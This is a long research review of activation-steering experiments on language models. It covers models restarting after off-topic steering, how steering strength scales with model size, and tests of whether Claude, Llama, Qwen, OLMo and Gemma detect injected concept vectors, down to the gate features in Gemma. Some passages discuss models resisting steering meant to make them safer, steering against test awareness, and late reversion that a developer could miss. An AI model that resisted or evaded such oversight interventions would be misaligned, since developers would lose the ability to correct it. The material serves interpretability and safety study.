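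The researchers give three possible explanations for the other half. The model's own correction, in which it acknowledges the mistake and begins again, may be a stronger cue than an ordinary opening. Correcting itself may activate later components that keep the reply on topic. The model may use the steering as information about which direction to suppress. Only the last two would involve resistance inside the network, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them from the first.

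The way the episodes were selected may also have widened the gap. An episode counts as a recovery only if the judge preferred the final attempt, whereas the continuations of the supplied openings were not filtered for quality. Copying the failed attempt and the restart phrase into fresh steered runs, and scoring every continuation, would remove this bias and show how much of the effect comes from the wording of the correction.

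### Latents that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues next looked for parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They paired each of the 38 questions with its own answer and then with an answer to another question, and found 26 latents whose activation differed between the two. Setting these latents to zero during steering lowered the restart rate by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before, so the ablation did not simply weaken the steering. Ablating random latents with similar activity did not reduce restarts.

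These latents may not form a mechanism for detecting off-topic text. Only about half of them are more active when the answer doesn't match the question, and the rest show little difference or are less active. Some of the latents' labels concern hesitation or uncertainty, while others concern formatting and the ends of sentences. Goodfire, the company that provided the autoencoder, generated the labels automatically, and such labels are often unreliable.

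The researchers repeated the ablation on 20 new questions, with about 240 trials per condition. The model recovered 12 times without ablation and 9 times with all 26 latents removed. It recovered 8 times with only the latents that favour off-topic text removed, and 7 times with only the others removed. If the first group detected the problem and the second did something unrelated, recoveries should have fallen only when the first group was removed. But with so few recoveries, these differences could easily be chance.

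In the 146 episodes with recorded activations, the 26 latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in replies that needed no correction. Their activity began to change before the restart phrase appeared. They may be part of an internal signal that leads to the restart, or they may reflect the model processing the off-topic words it has just written. Three-quarters of the restarts remain after the latents are ablated, so other parts of the model must be able to produce them. The experiment doesn't show whether those parts were active all along or became more active after the ablation.

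### Asking and training for more restarts

When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed that it was going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had smaller effects in smaller models. It was the most effective of six instructions that the researchers tried, some of which told the model that it was being distracted and named the latent.

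The instruction made the model try to correct itself more often, but slightly under half of the restarts improved the answer, about the same share as without the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may make phrases like "wait" more likely without engaging any existing monitoring process.

Training had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write answers that go off topic, followed by an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. In one example, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into a description of Roman aqueducts. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic, and mixed these examples with normal answers in nine different proportions. They then recalibrated the steering strength for each trained model.

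The model restarted more often when the training data contained more correction examples, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. The model may have learned the wording of a correction without the ability to carry it out, or the ongoing steering may limit how good any second attempt can be. This training involved no steering, so the model never practised correcting itself while a steering vector was active. Training a model to detect steering is a different approach, and more restarts would not show that that training had worked.

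### Silent recovery and untested kinds of steering

The recovery rate includes only corrections that the model states explicitly. A reply that starts with body positions and gradually turns into a sound explanation of probability counts as a single attempt. Both Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models may therefore recover more often than the figures suggest.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with a second judge, which rated from 0 to 10 how far a response moved back towards the question. A person then rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores, and gave an average of 3.3 to those the judge had scored 8 or higher. The judge had wrongly counted several other things as recovery, including replies that never left the topic and replies written entirely in another language. The researchers drew no figures from the judge's ratings, so the rate of silent recovery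 remains unknown.

The researchers also tested only harmless questions and mostly concrete, unrelated topics. An engineer is more likely to steer a model away from sycophancy, or to stop it from recognising that it is in a test. This kind of steering changes how the model answers rather than what it talks about, so the reply may contain nothing that looks like a mistake. The prefilling result gives some reason to expect fewer restarts in that case, because the text would be a weaker cue, but the researchers did not test this. They warn that resistance to steering could protect a model from someone tampering with its activations, but could also undo steering meant to make it safer.

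The prefilled model also restarted late, even after 2,000 characters (roughly a page) of off-topic text. A developer who checks only the first sentences of steered replies could therefore miss a later return to the original behaviour and conclude that a vector works.

### Steering strength and model size

If larger models resist steering more, methods that work on small models may fail on the ones that matter most. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested this on the chat models of the Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built refusal vectors from contrasting answers to harmful requests, added them at one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's choice between a refusing and a complying answer changed. The largest effect at any layer shrank as the models grew. The researchers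 fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. It gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so almost all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three data points closely almost whatever the true relationship is, so it says little about other sizes.

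Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it, but they did not test this. McKenzie and colleagues regard the result as consistent with theirs. However, the model in this test only has to choose an answer letter, so it has no off-topic text to read and no chance to start again. Any resistance would have to occur within a single pass through the network, as self-repair does.

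The decline could also come from how researchers measure steering strength. If the residual stream has length 100 in a small model and 200 in a larger one, a steering vector of length 20 is a fifth of the first and a tenth of the second. The larger model may then seem more resistant only because it received a weaker push. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that when the push wasn't adjusted for the length of the residual stream, its relative size varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to model size. Without that adjustment, larger models looked easier to steer in their tests, the reverse of what Ali and colleagues had found.

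Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the stream's length and chose the layer and fraction for each model using concepts that were not in the final test. Steering towards a concept such as Paris worked at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. There was no significant trend with size, although the best estimate was a slight increase and the data could not rule out a moderate one. Steering also worked in five larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B. But the researchers measured only how the vector changed the probabilities of certain words after neutral prompts, so the models had no task to return to.

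The choice of layer can matter as much as the strength. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a vector added at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while one added at layer 13 had no effect. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every layer. McKenzie and colleagues controlled for strength by adjusting it until the models' first attempts were equally poor, but the number of layers after the steering differed between models.

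Tests on longer replies also give conflicting results. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo 2 models towards four unwanted traits, such as toxicity, using four methods. They gave the replies a combined score for steering success, coherence and variety. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of trait and method, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 2. They did not scale the vectors to the length of each model's residual stream, so part of the difference may again come from the units.

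UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes a study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues that found the opposite. They steered open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, towards 512 concepts and observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Their method adds a vector at every layer, which might overcome the corrections that later layers make when a vector is added at only one. But Deshpande and colleagues also steered at every layer in their main experiments, so this alone cannot explain the disagreement.

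Larger models might also have a narrower range of steering strengths that work. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at some strengths, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The post suggests that larger models may store such facts more redundantly, which would make this test harder than most uses of steering. A commenter who had used a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters reported no clear limit as the models got larger.

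## Claude and open models asked whether a thought was injected

Llama-3.3-70B can return to a question after reading its own off-topic text, so its restarts don't show that it detects the steering vector. To test for detection, researchers have to ask the model about the vector before the vector has affected any text the model can read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports such a test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025, and other groups have since repeated the test on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

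### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The main experiment had four steps.

1. Lindsey chose 50 random words, such as "dust" and "oceans". For each word, the model received the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and Lindsey recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the reply.
2. Subtracting the average recording for other words left a concept vector for each word.
3. In a new conversation, the prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
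4. On injection trials, Lindsey added a concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, the model received the same prompt with no vector.

Lindsey built a few of the vectors from pairs of prompts, such as an "all caps" vector from a prompt in capitals and a control prompt. When Lindsey injected this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and linked it to loudness or shouting. Without the vector, it replied that it detected nothing.

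The order of these two statements matters because a model that has already written about shouting could infer from its own words that someone is steering it. If it reports an injected thought before mentioning shouting, its text contains no such clue, so the report must depend on something inside the network. Lindsey therefore did not count late reports as successes. In one, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then said it detected a thought about amphitheaters.

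Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question first because a model asked what it is thinking about, while a vector pushes it to say "love", may answer "love" without having registered anything about its own state. To answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts, the model seems to also need to register at least that something is unusual. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but did not look for that representation in the network.

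### How often Claude succeeded

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and claimed to detect an injected thought before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The best layer was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The other Claude models mostly did worse, and their success rates had no clear relation to their general ability.

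At low strengths, the models usually denied detecting anything. At high strengths, the concept took over the reply, as when a model injected with "vegetables" answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The models detected some concepts at strengths where they missed others, and they were best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Base models, which had only been through pretraining, often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected, and none had a success rate on injection trials above its false positive rate. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also gave many false positives. Later training therefore affects how willing a model is to report a thought, whether or not it affects what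 the model can detect.

Vectors with random directions were less effective. Opus 4.1 reported none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on only 9 of 100 trials. The words it named showed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up.

The prompt also helped the model by explaining what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

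### Prefilled words and deliberate control

Lindsey also tested whether models use information about their own states to judge whether they meant to say something. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey wrote its answer, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that word, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the vector after the prefilled answer did not have this effect, so the model seems to check what it was representing before it answered. The injection worked best at a layer just past the middle of the network, which suggests a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts.

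Lindsey also tested whether instructions could change a model's internal states. He told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. In all the models, the activations were closer to the word's concept vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Some trace of the word often remained even when the model was told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the trace had disappeared by the final layer, so it had little chance to affect the text. Lindsey notes that a model may not need to be aware of its own state to do this.

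### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey tested the simplest objection to the main experiment, that injecting a vector might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often when Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking it unrelated questions to which the answer was "no".

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a more sensitive version of this test on Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a vector into one sentence of the prompt, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". They counted an injection as detected if it raised the difference at all. By this measure, the model was right 97.3% of the time when they injected strong vectors at the first layer, compared with 50%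 for guessing.

The same vectors had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At that layer and strength, injection raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01 logits. The apparent detection was therefore entirely a general push towards "yes". "NO" also started 3.96 logits ahead on average and was still 0.77 ahead after the injection, so a model answering normally would usually have denied the injection.

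This result raises a question about Lindsey's control, which counted answers instead of measuring logits. Suppose an injection adds 3 logits to "yes" on every question. If "no" starts 10 logits ahead, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the model keeps answering "no". If "no" starts 2 logits ahead, the probability rises from 12% to 73%. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* points out that control questions with very obvious answers could hide a shift toward "yes" that is large enough to change the answer about injected thoughts. This weakens Lindsey's control, but nobody outside Anthropic can measure Claude's logits to find out whether such a shift explains Lindsey's result.

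The same post repeats the logit comparison on 14 open models. On average, injection shifted the detection question by only 0.01 logits more than the control questions, but the models varied widely. The detection question shifted by 4.1 logits more than the controls in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 2.8 logits less in one with 32 billion. The near-perfect match in Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not hold for all models.

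The post suggests that injection makes models less certain, rather than more inclined to agree, which would weaken both a confident "no" and a confident "yes". On control questions with obvious "yes" answers, such as whether the Earth is round, several models did move towards "no". Others moved further towards "yes", so loss of certainty cannot be the whole explanation either.

### Finding the injected sentence

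A general push towards "yes" cannot help a model decide which of several sentences a vector was injected into. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten short sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and compared the logits for the answers 1 to 10. They repeated this with the vector in each of the ten positions, so that a preference for one number would not raise the score. The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

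They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. With strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower when the strengths were closer together. Llama-3.1-8B can therefore use information about an injection even though its yes-or-no answers contain none.

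In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how demanding this task is. They used nine sentences and the OLMo 3 models, whose developers have published copies from every stage of training. With the best settings, the 32-billion-parameter base model found the altered sentence 89.6% of the time. A model can therefore locate an injection without the later training that Lindsey's models needed to give reliable yes-or-no reports.

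For comparison, Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations just before it answers. The probe found the sentence in 37.2% of trials even before the language model was trained, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was still guessing. A vector several times as long as the normal activations evidently leaves a trace that attention carries forward even with random weights. During training, the model learns to turn that trace into an answer. The model is using internal information, but this does not imply that it could report on more complicated processes, such as its reasons for an answer.

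### How the injected vector fades

Both of Hahami and colleagues' tasks worked only when they injected the vector in the first few layers. By layer 15, the model was guessing. To find out why, they followed the vector through the network. If r is the residual stream at some layer and v is the injected vector, the amount that remains along v is

remaining = (r with injection − r without injection) · v / (length of v).

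This amount fell roughly exponentially over the layers after the injection. The cosine similarity between the altered and unaltered streams also returned towards 1.

The first measurement is good evidence of compensation, because a fall along v means that later layers, on balance, wrote against the vector. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other, which could produce such a fall, but the experiment did not identify the layers or components responsible. The second measurement is weaker evidence. The norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a difference of constant size would become a smaller share of the stream, and the similarity would rise without any correction.

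Measurements by Hahami and colleagues suggest that late injections, such as those at layer 20, fail because too few layers remain for the model to work out the answer. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The right answer then emerged slowly at the end of the prompt. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens gave the correct number 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Hahami and colleagues argue that late injections fail partly because the network weakens them, but an early injection passes through more layers, so it should fade more.

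Late injections were also weaker relative to the stream, because the researchers used the same range of vector lengths at every layer and the stream is usually longer in later layers. Rubin and colleagues scaled the vector to the stream, and their model was still far better at finding an injection at layer 0 than at layer 6 (89.6% against 37.7%), so relative strength is probably not the only reason late injections are harder to find.

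Claude's best layer, by contrast, was two-thirds of the way through the network. The two results may be compatible. Lindsey's vector was present during both the question and the reply, so Claude did not have to carry information forward from an earlier sentence, as Llama had to. A model can also report a vector that has largely faded where the experimenter added it, once attention heads have carried the information to later positions.

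### Naming a concept without detecting it

Any test that asks a model to name the injected concept is affected by a problem that Morris and Plunkett called causal bypassing in 2025. The injection is meant to change the model's internal state, and the model is meant to detect that change and report it as a result. But an injection can also cause an accurate report directly. A vector for "oceans" makes the word "oceans" more likely, so the model may name the concept correctly without having detected anything. Hahami and colleagues left naming out of their tests for this reason.

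*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tests Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models of the Mamba type, which carry a running memory from one token to the next. The evaluator injected a concept and supplied the start of the model's reply, which already claimed to detect a thought, so the model only had to name it. The injected concept was the most likely next word in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. Because neither model had to decide whether a concept had been injected, the paper does not treat these results as spontaneous detection.

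Lindsey's setup makes this kind of bypassing harder, because the model has to claim detection before it names the concept. But the push to talk about oceans could still indirectly lead the model to say "yes", because that answer lets it mention them. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention oceans after either answer. Opus 4.1 still reported injected thoughts on 18% of 50 trials, about as often as before.

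A third version has two separate steps. The injection first makes the model say "yes", either through a general push or because the model registers that something is unusual. The still-active vector then supplies the right word. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking open models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. A model that detects the specific concept should say "yes" more often when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. In these models, at least, the "yes" does not depend on which concept is present. Lindsey's control with the changed prompt does not rule out the same two steps in Claude.

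### Detecting an anomaly and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied the two steps separately in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, using Lindsey's prompt with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model ever named the right concept in more than 14% of replies, averaged over strengths. There were no false positives, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the actual false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

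When Qwen reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts, as if the models were defaulting to a typical noun. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is.

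This argument is weaker than it looks because of how the replies were graded. The grader counted any guess with a related meaning as correct, so "weather" would count for "lightning". The wrong guesses were therefore unrelated to the injected concept by definition. This doesn't explain why so many of them were "apple", but the wrong guesses alone cannot show whether the models had partial information about the concept.

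Three further experiments give better evidence that detection and identification are separate. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made the concept word appear earlier in the conversation, as if the model had said it. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 18 percentage points and its rate of detection by at most 11 points. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen still reported a thought almost as often, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. In the third, they measured how far into its replies Qwen made its guesses. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. All three results fit a model that first detects an anomaly, after which the vector pushes it towards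 the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether injection pushed models towards answering "yes" by asking questions that resembled the original one. Answers to ordinary factual questions hardly changed, but at one setting Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to have hands that it could feel, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layers, Qwen detected injections more often than it made these claims. At many other layers, however, it was about as likely to report an injection in another model, whose conversation it was reading, as in itself. Only the layers where these two rates differ provide evidence of detection.

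An earlier version of the paper took that difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. The researchers lost confidence in this reading after they rewrote the long prompt about another model to ask about Qwen itself. Reports were just as rare, which suggests that the prompt's length caused much of the difference. With a short prompt about another model, the difference was smaller, but that prompt used an unfamiliar conversation format.

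### Unusual activations and unusual prompts

If models detect only that something is unusual, they may not be able to tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment. In these trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

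When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's results, but they also often classified the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. This mistake is understandable because the prompt does put the concept into the model's activations, and neither answer describes that. When the researchers added a third answer for changes made through the text, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version of the test.

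Singh and colleagues conclude that a model could succeed in the original test through a general sensitivity to irregularity. Their example is a rule that reports an intervention whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's own states. They also acknowledge that a model could monitor its states without knowing where their contents came from. Their results therefore count against detection of interventions as such, but don't rule out that these models monitor their states in some way.

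### A signal that the output denies

A model may also carry evidence of an injection and still deny that one occurred. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a vector while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The model was therefore unsteered when it processed the question, and could detect the injection only through the attention keys and values cached from the earlier tokens.

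With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document that explained how information about earlier states can reach later tokens. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with the same question, so the added text's length doesn't explain the increase.

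The logit lens showed a signal of the injection even when the final answer was "no". The probability of "yes" after an injection began to differ from the control at about layer 48 of 64. The gap was largest at layers 58 to 62, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models. In replies that denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times the ratio on control trials. The reason the signal weakens is uncertain. Training may discourage claims about internal states, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point to a possible counterpart in Gemma 3 27B, a circuit that produces a default "no".

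The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning injection, gave between 68% and 84% accuracy, averaged over injection and control trials. Meaningless filler text gave the best result. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as the correct description. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38% instead of raising it. Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, reached 89% with the document. Failure on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot detect an injection.

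Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran their own controls for a general bias towards answering "yes". Answers to questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors had almost no effect. Answers to questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. This last control supports the result for the informative prompt, where the shift was 39 points, more strongly than the results for the other prompts.

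The stored information also included the injected concept. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice near the final layers with the logit lens. Under the best prompt, it chose correctly in 99.9% of cases for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". On average, the choice carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely options to about three. The vector could not have produced these answers simply by making the concept word more likely, because the answers were numbers and the vector was no longer active.

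This seems to conflict with the claim that detection carries no content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection's effects may persist and influence a choice from a list without the model recognising them as the result of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The model identified the injected thought best under a prompt where it detected injections no better than chance, so its choice from the list cannot have depended on first reporting an injection.

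### Which claims hold for which models

The tests support different claims for different models.

| Model | What the tests support | What they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Detects and names a concept on about 20% of trials with the best settings, before mentioning it | That one process does both, or that the model represents its own state |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finds an altered sentence and compares strengths after early injections | Yes-or-no detection |
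| OLMo 3 32B (base) | Finds an altered sentence | A general ability to report internal processes |
| Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B | Detects an anomaly, at some layers | Reliable identification |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B | Distinguishes an injection from an ordinary trial | Telling an injection from an unusual prompt |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Carries evidence of a past injection and reports it under some prompts | Reliable reports under a plain prompt |

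The most widely supported claim is that an injected vector can leave evidence inside a model that can change what the model reports. The evidence that models identify concepts by inspecting their own states is much weaker, because an active vector can make a model produce the right word without such inspection. Claude's result is the most impressive by Lindsey's criteria but the hardest to check. Nobody has published the mismatch test, the logit comparison or the three-answer test for Claude.

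As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a detection rate for any Claude model after Opus 4.1. The closest later work, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a limited set of internal representations that it can put into words and hold in mind on request. When the prompt told the model to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, while its middle layers represented words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". These representations could carry the information a model needs to report an injection, but their existence doesn't show how often a newer model would report one. The 20% figure describes two models from 2025 under one prompt, and both training and prompting can change such figures a great deal.

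## How Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the computation that turns an injected vector into a report of an injected thought in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They used the prompt with which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had succeeded on about 20% of trials, and extended Lindsey's list of 50 concepts to 500. For each concept, they injected the vector at layer 37 with strength 4 and asked the model 100 times whether it detected a thought.

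Gemma reported an injection on 38% of these trials and on none of the control trials. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them. It did best with concrete, vivid concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns. After an injection of "irony", Gemma denied detecting anything and then compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke", so a vector can affect the model's reply even when the model doesn't report it.

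The absence of false positives depends on the trial number in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used Lindsey's prompt, which numbers each trial, with the numbers 1 to 10. With some other numbers, the model reported injected thoughts when there were none. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

Detection worked best when the researchers injected the vector in the middle layers. To measure identification separately, they started the reply for the model with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let it name the concept. The model named the concept more accurately the later they injected the vector. A late vector can push the model directly towards the right word, while detection seems to need several more layers of processing after the injection.

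### Testing for a single direction

Macar and colleagues tested whether the model detects some concept vectors more often simply because they point along a direction that makes it say "yes". They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the best candidate for such a direction. They then split each concept vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, and swapped one of these at a time with the corresponding part of a random concept from the other group.

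For the well-detected concepts, swapping the part of the vector along the direction lowered detection from 66% to 39%, and swapping the rest lowered it to 44%. Detection therefore depends on both parts about equally.

A further test injected opposite vectors, A − B and B − A, for pairs of concepts A and B. If a single direction d decided the answer, injecting a vector v would change the model's score by v · d, and injecting −v would change it by −(v · d). At most one of the two vectors could then push the model towards reporting an injection. Both vectors led to reports in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts.

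This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but not every general effect that favors "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* proposes that injection makes the model less certain, which could weaken a default "no" whatever the vector's direction.

### How opposite vectors can have the same effect

To find the components responsible for detection, Macar and colleagues took one layer's MLP or attention part at a time and replaced its output with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised the rate of reports when they copied its output from an injected run into a clean one. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

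They then looked inside the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its latents, here called features, to predict an MLP's output from its input. Some features in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards "No" when it answers the question about injected thoughts. The most influential gate, in layer 45, is normally active just before an emphatic "no" in ordinary text.

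This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the experimenter adds or subtracts more of the vector, so a plot of activity against injection strength forms an inverted V. A feature that responds to only one direction cannot produce this shape, because if adding the vector lowers its activity, subtracting the vector must raise it or leave it unchanged.

Two earlier features that respond to injections in opposite directions can together produce the shape. Suppose feature A's activation is 2α when the strength α is positive, feature B's is −2α when α is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. Each feature subtracts its activation from a gate that starts at 10.

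| Strength α | A | B | Gate suppressed by A only | Gate suppressed by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| +4 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Macar and colleagues call such earlier features evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular content, such as a feature for geological terms that becomes active when the injected concept is granite. Others, including several that are normally active around interjections, respond to many concepts. Different vectors therefore activate different carriers, but these carriers suppress many of the same gates. The researchers compare this to models trained to detect steering, in which later layers turn different vectors towards one shared direction.

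### Resetting the gates and the carriers

In these experiments, ablating a feature meant returning it to the activation it has without an injection. For a gate, this restores the default "no". When the researchers ablated the 200 strongest gates during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse test, they set the gates to their suppressed activations without injecting anything, and the model reported an injected thought on up to 25.1% of trials. So suppressing the gates is enough to cause some false reports, but the model reports injected thoughts more often when there is a real injection.

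The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no measurable effect in either test. Gemma therefore seems to report an injected vector mainly because a default push towards "no" is removed, much as a logit in GPT-2 Small recovers when copy suppression stops.

No small group of carriers had a comparable effect. Lowering detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting 441,000 of them, and copying the activations of all these carriers into clean runs produced reports on only about 10.5% of trials. These results are consistent with many features each contributing a little evidence. However, the evidence for the carriers' role is weaker than the evidence for the gates' role, because resetting so many features may undo much of what the injection does to the MLPs.

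There is more direct evidence for the link between carriers and gates. For six concepts, resetting all the carriers identified for the main gate raised its activity during an injection from around 2,000 to between 3,800 and 5,950. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen these features for how strongly they suppressed that gate. But resetting features with weak links to the gate had hardly any effect. The carriers also suppressed the gate for "monuments", which the model never detected, though less than for concepts it detected well. The model may therefore fail to report a concept because the concept suppresses the gates too little, even though the network has responded to it.

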